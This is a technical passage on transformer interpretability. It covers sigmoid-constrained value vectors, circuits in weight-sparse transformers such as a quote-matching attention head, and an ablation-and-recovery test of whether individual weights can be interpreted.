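*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) applies a sigmoid to each entry of the value vector, so that $v_j = \sigma(W_V x_j)$, and leaves the output matrix unconstrained. Each entry then lies between 0 and 1 and can indicate how strongly a feature is present.

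The entries of an ordinary value vector have no fixed meaning because the vector can be expressed in many equivalent bases. The sigmoid rules out nearly all of these changes of basis, but it does not make the entries meaningful, so Oskin added two training penalties, one favouring entries that are active in few contexts and one favouring values near 0 or 1. In five designs with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62 percent of the entries became selective, and the models performed about as well as a conventional one. Each design was trained only once.

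An earlier attempt instead constrained a head's output by tying it to the vocabulary. The values collapsed to a constant because writing the overall frequency of each token was the easiest way to reduce the loss.

The sigmoid adds no weights and does not widen the subspace the head writes to, so low rank does not explain the difference from conventional heads. A head with readable entries also does not necessarily have a single role. If 44 to 62 percent of the entries are readable, a head with 64 value dimensions would contain 28 to 40 separate detectors, possibly for unrelated features.

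### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers with sparse weights by setting all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Sparsity of this kind differs from low rank. A value matrix of GPT-2's size, 64 by 768, would have about 49 nonzero weights out of 49,152. Its rank could still be as high as 49, but those weights and their positions would be enough to describe it fully.

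The researchers trained these models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that performs each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Making the weights sparser at a fixed total model size shrank the circuits further but made the model worse at predicting text. This suggests that sparsity is what makes the circuits smaller.

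One circuit determines whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP detects opening quotation marks, and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies whether it is single or double. Because the key and the value use one dimension each, the operation needs only rank 1 for attending and rank 1 for copying.

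The head may also have other functions. The circuit's two neurons and two attention dimensions have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the components they examined have the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this more systematically for single MLP weights. They ablated a weight, had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, and then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The share of the effect that this recovers is

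$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L$ is the loss. A good rule recovers at least 75 percent, while its opposite recovers at most 25 percent. It must also apply to no more than half of all positions, and it has to hold up on new text.

In two weight-sparse models, 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. The models with 9.6 and 1.5 percent have the same architecture, so sparsity probably explains their difference. Most of the remaining weights failed, even in the sparse models.

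Researchers could use the same procedure on whole heads. They could ablate a head, restore it only where it matters according to a description, and count how many heads pass this test at each head dimension. They would also have to test a description of what information the head moves, because a rule about when a head matters doesn't specify what it does there.
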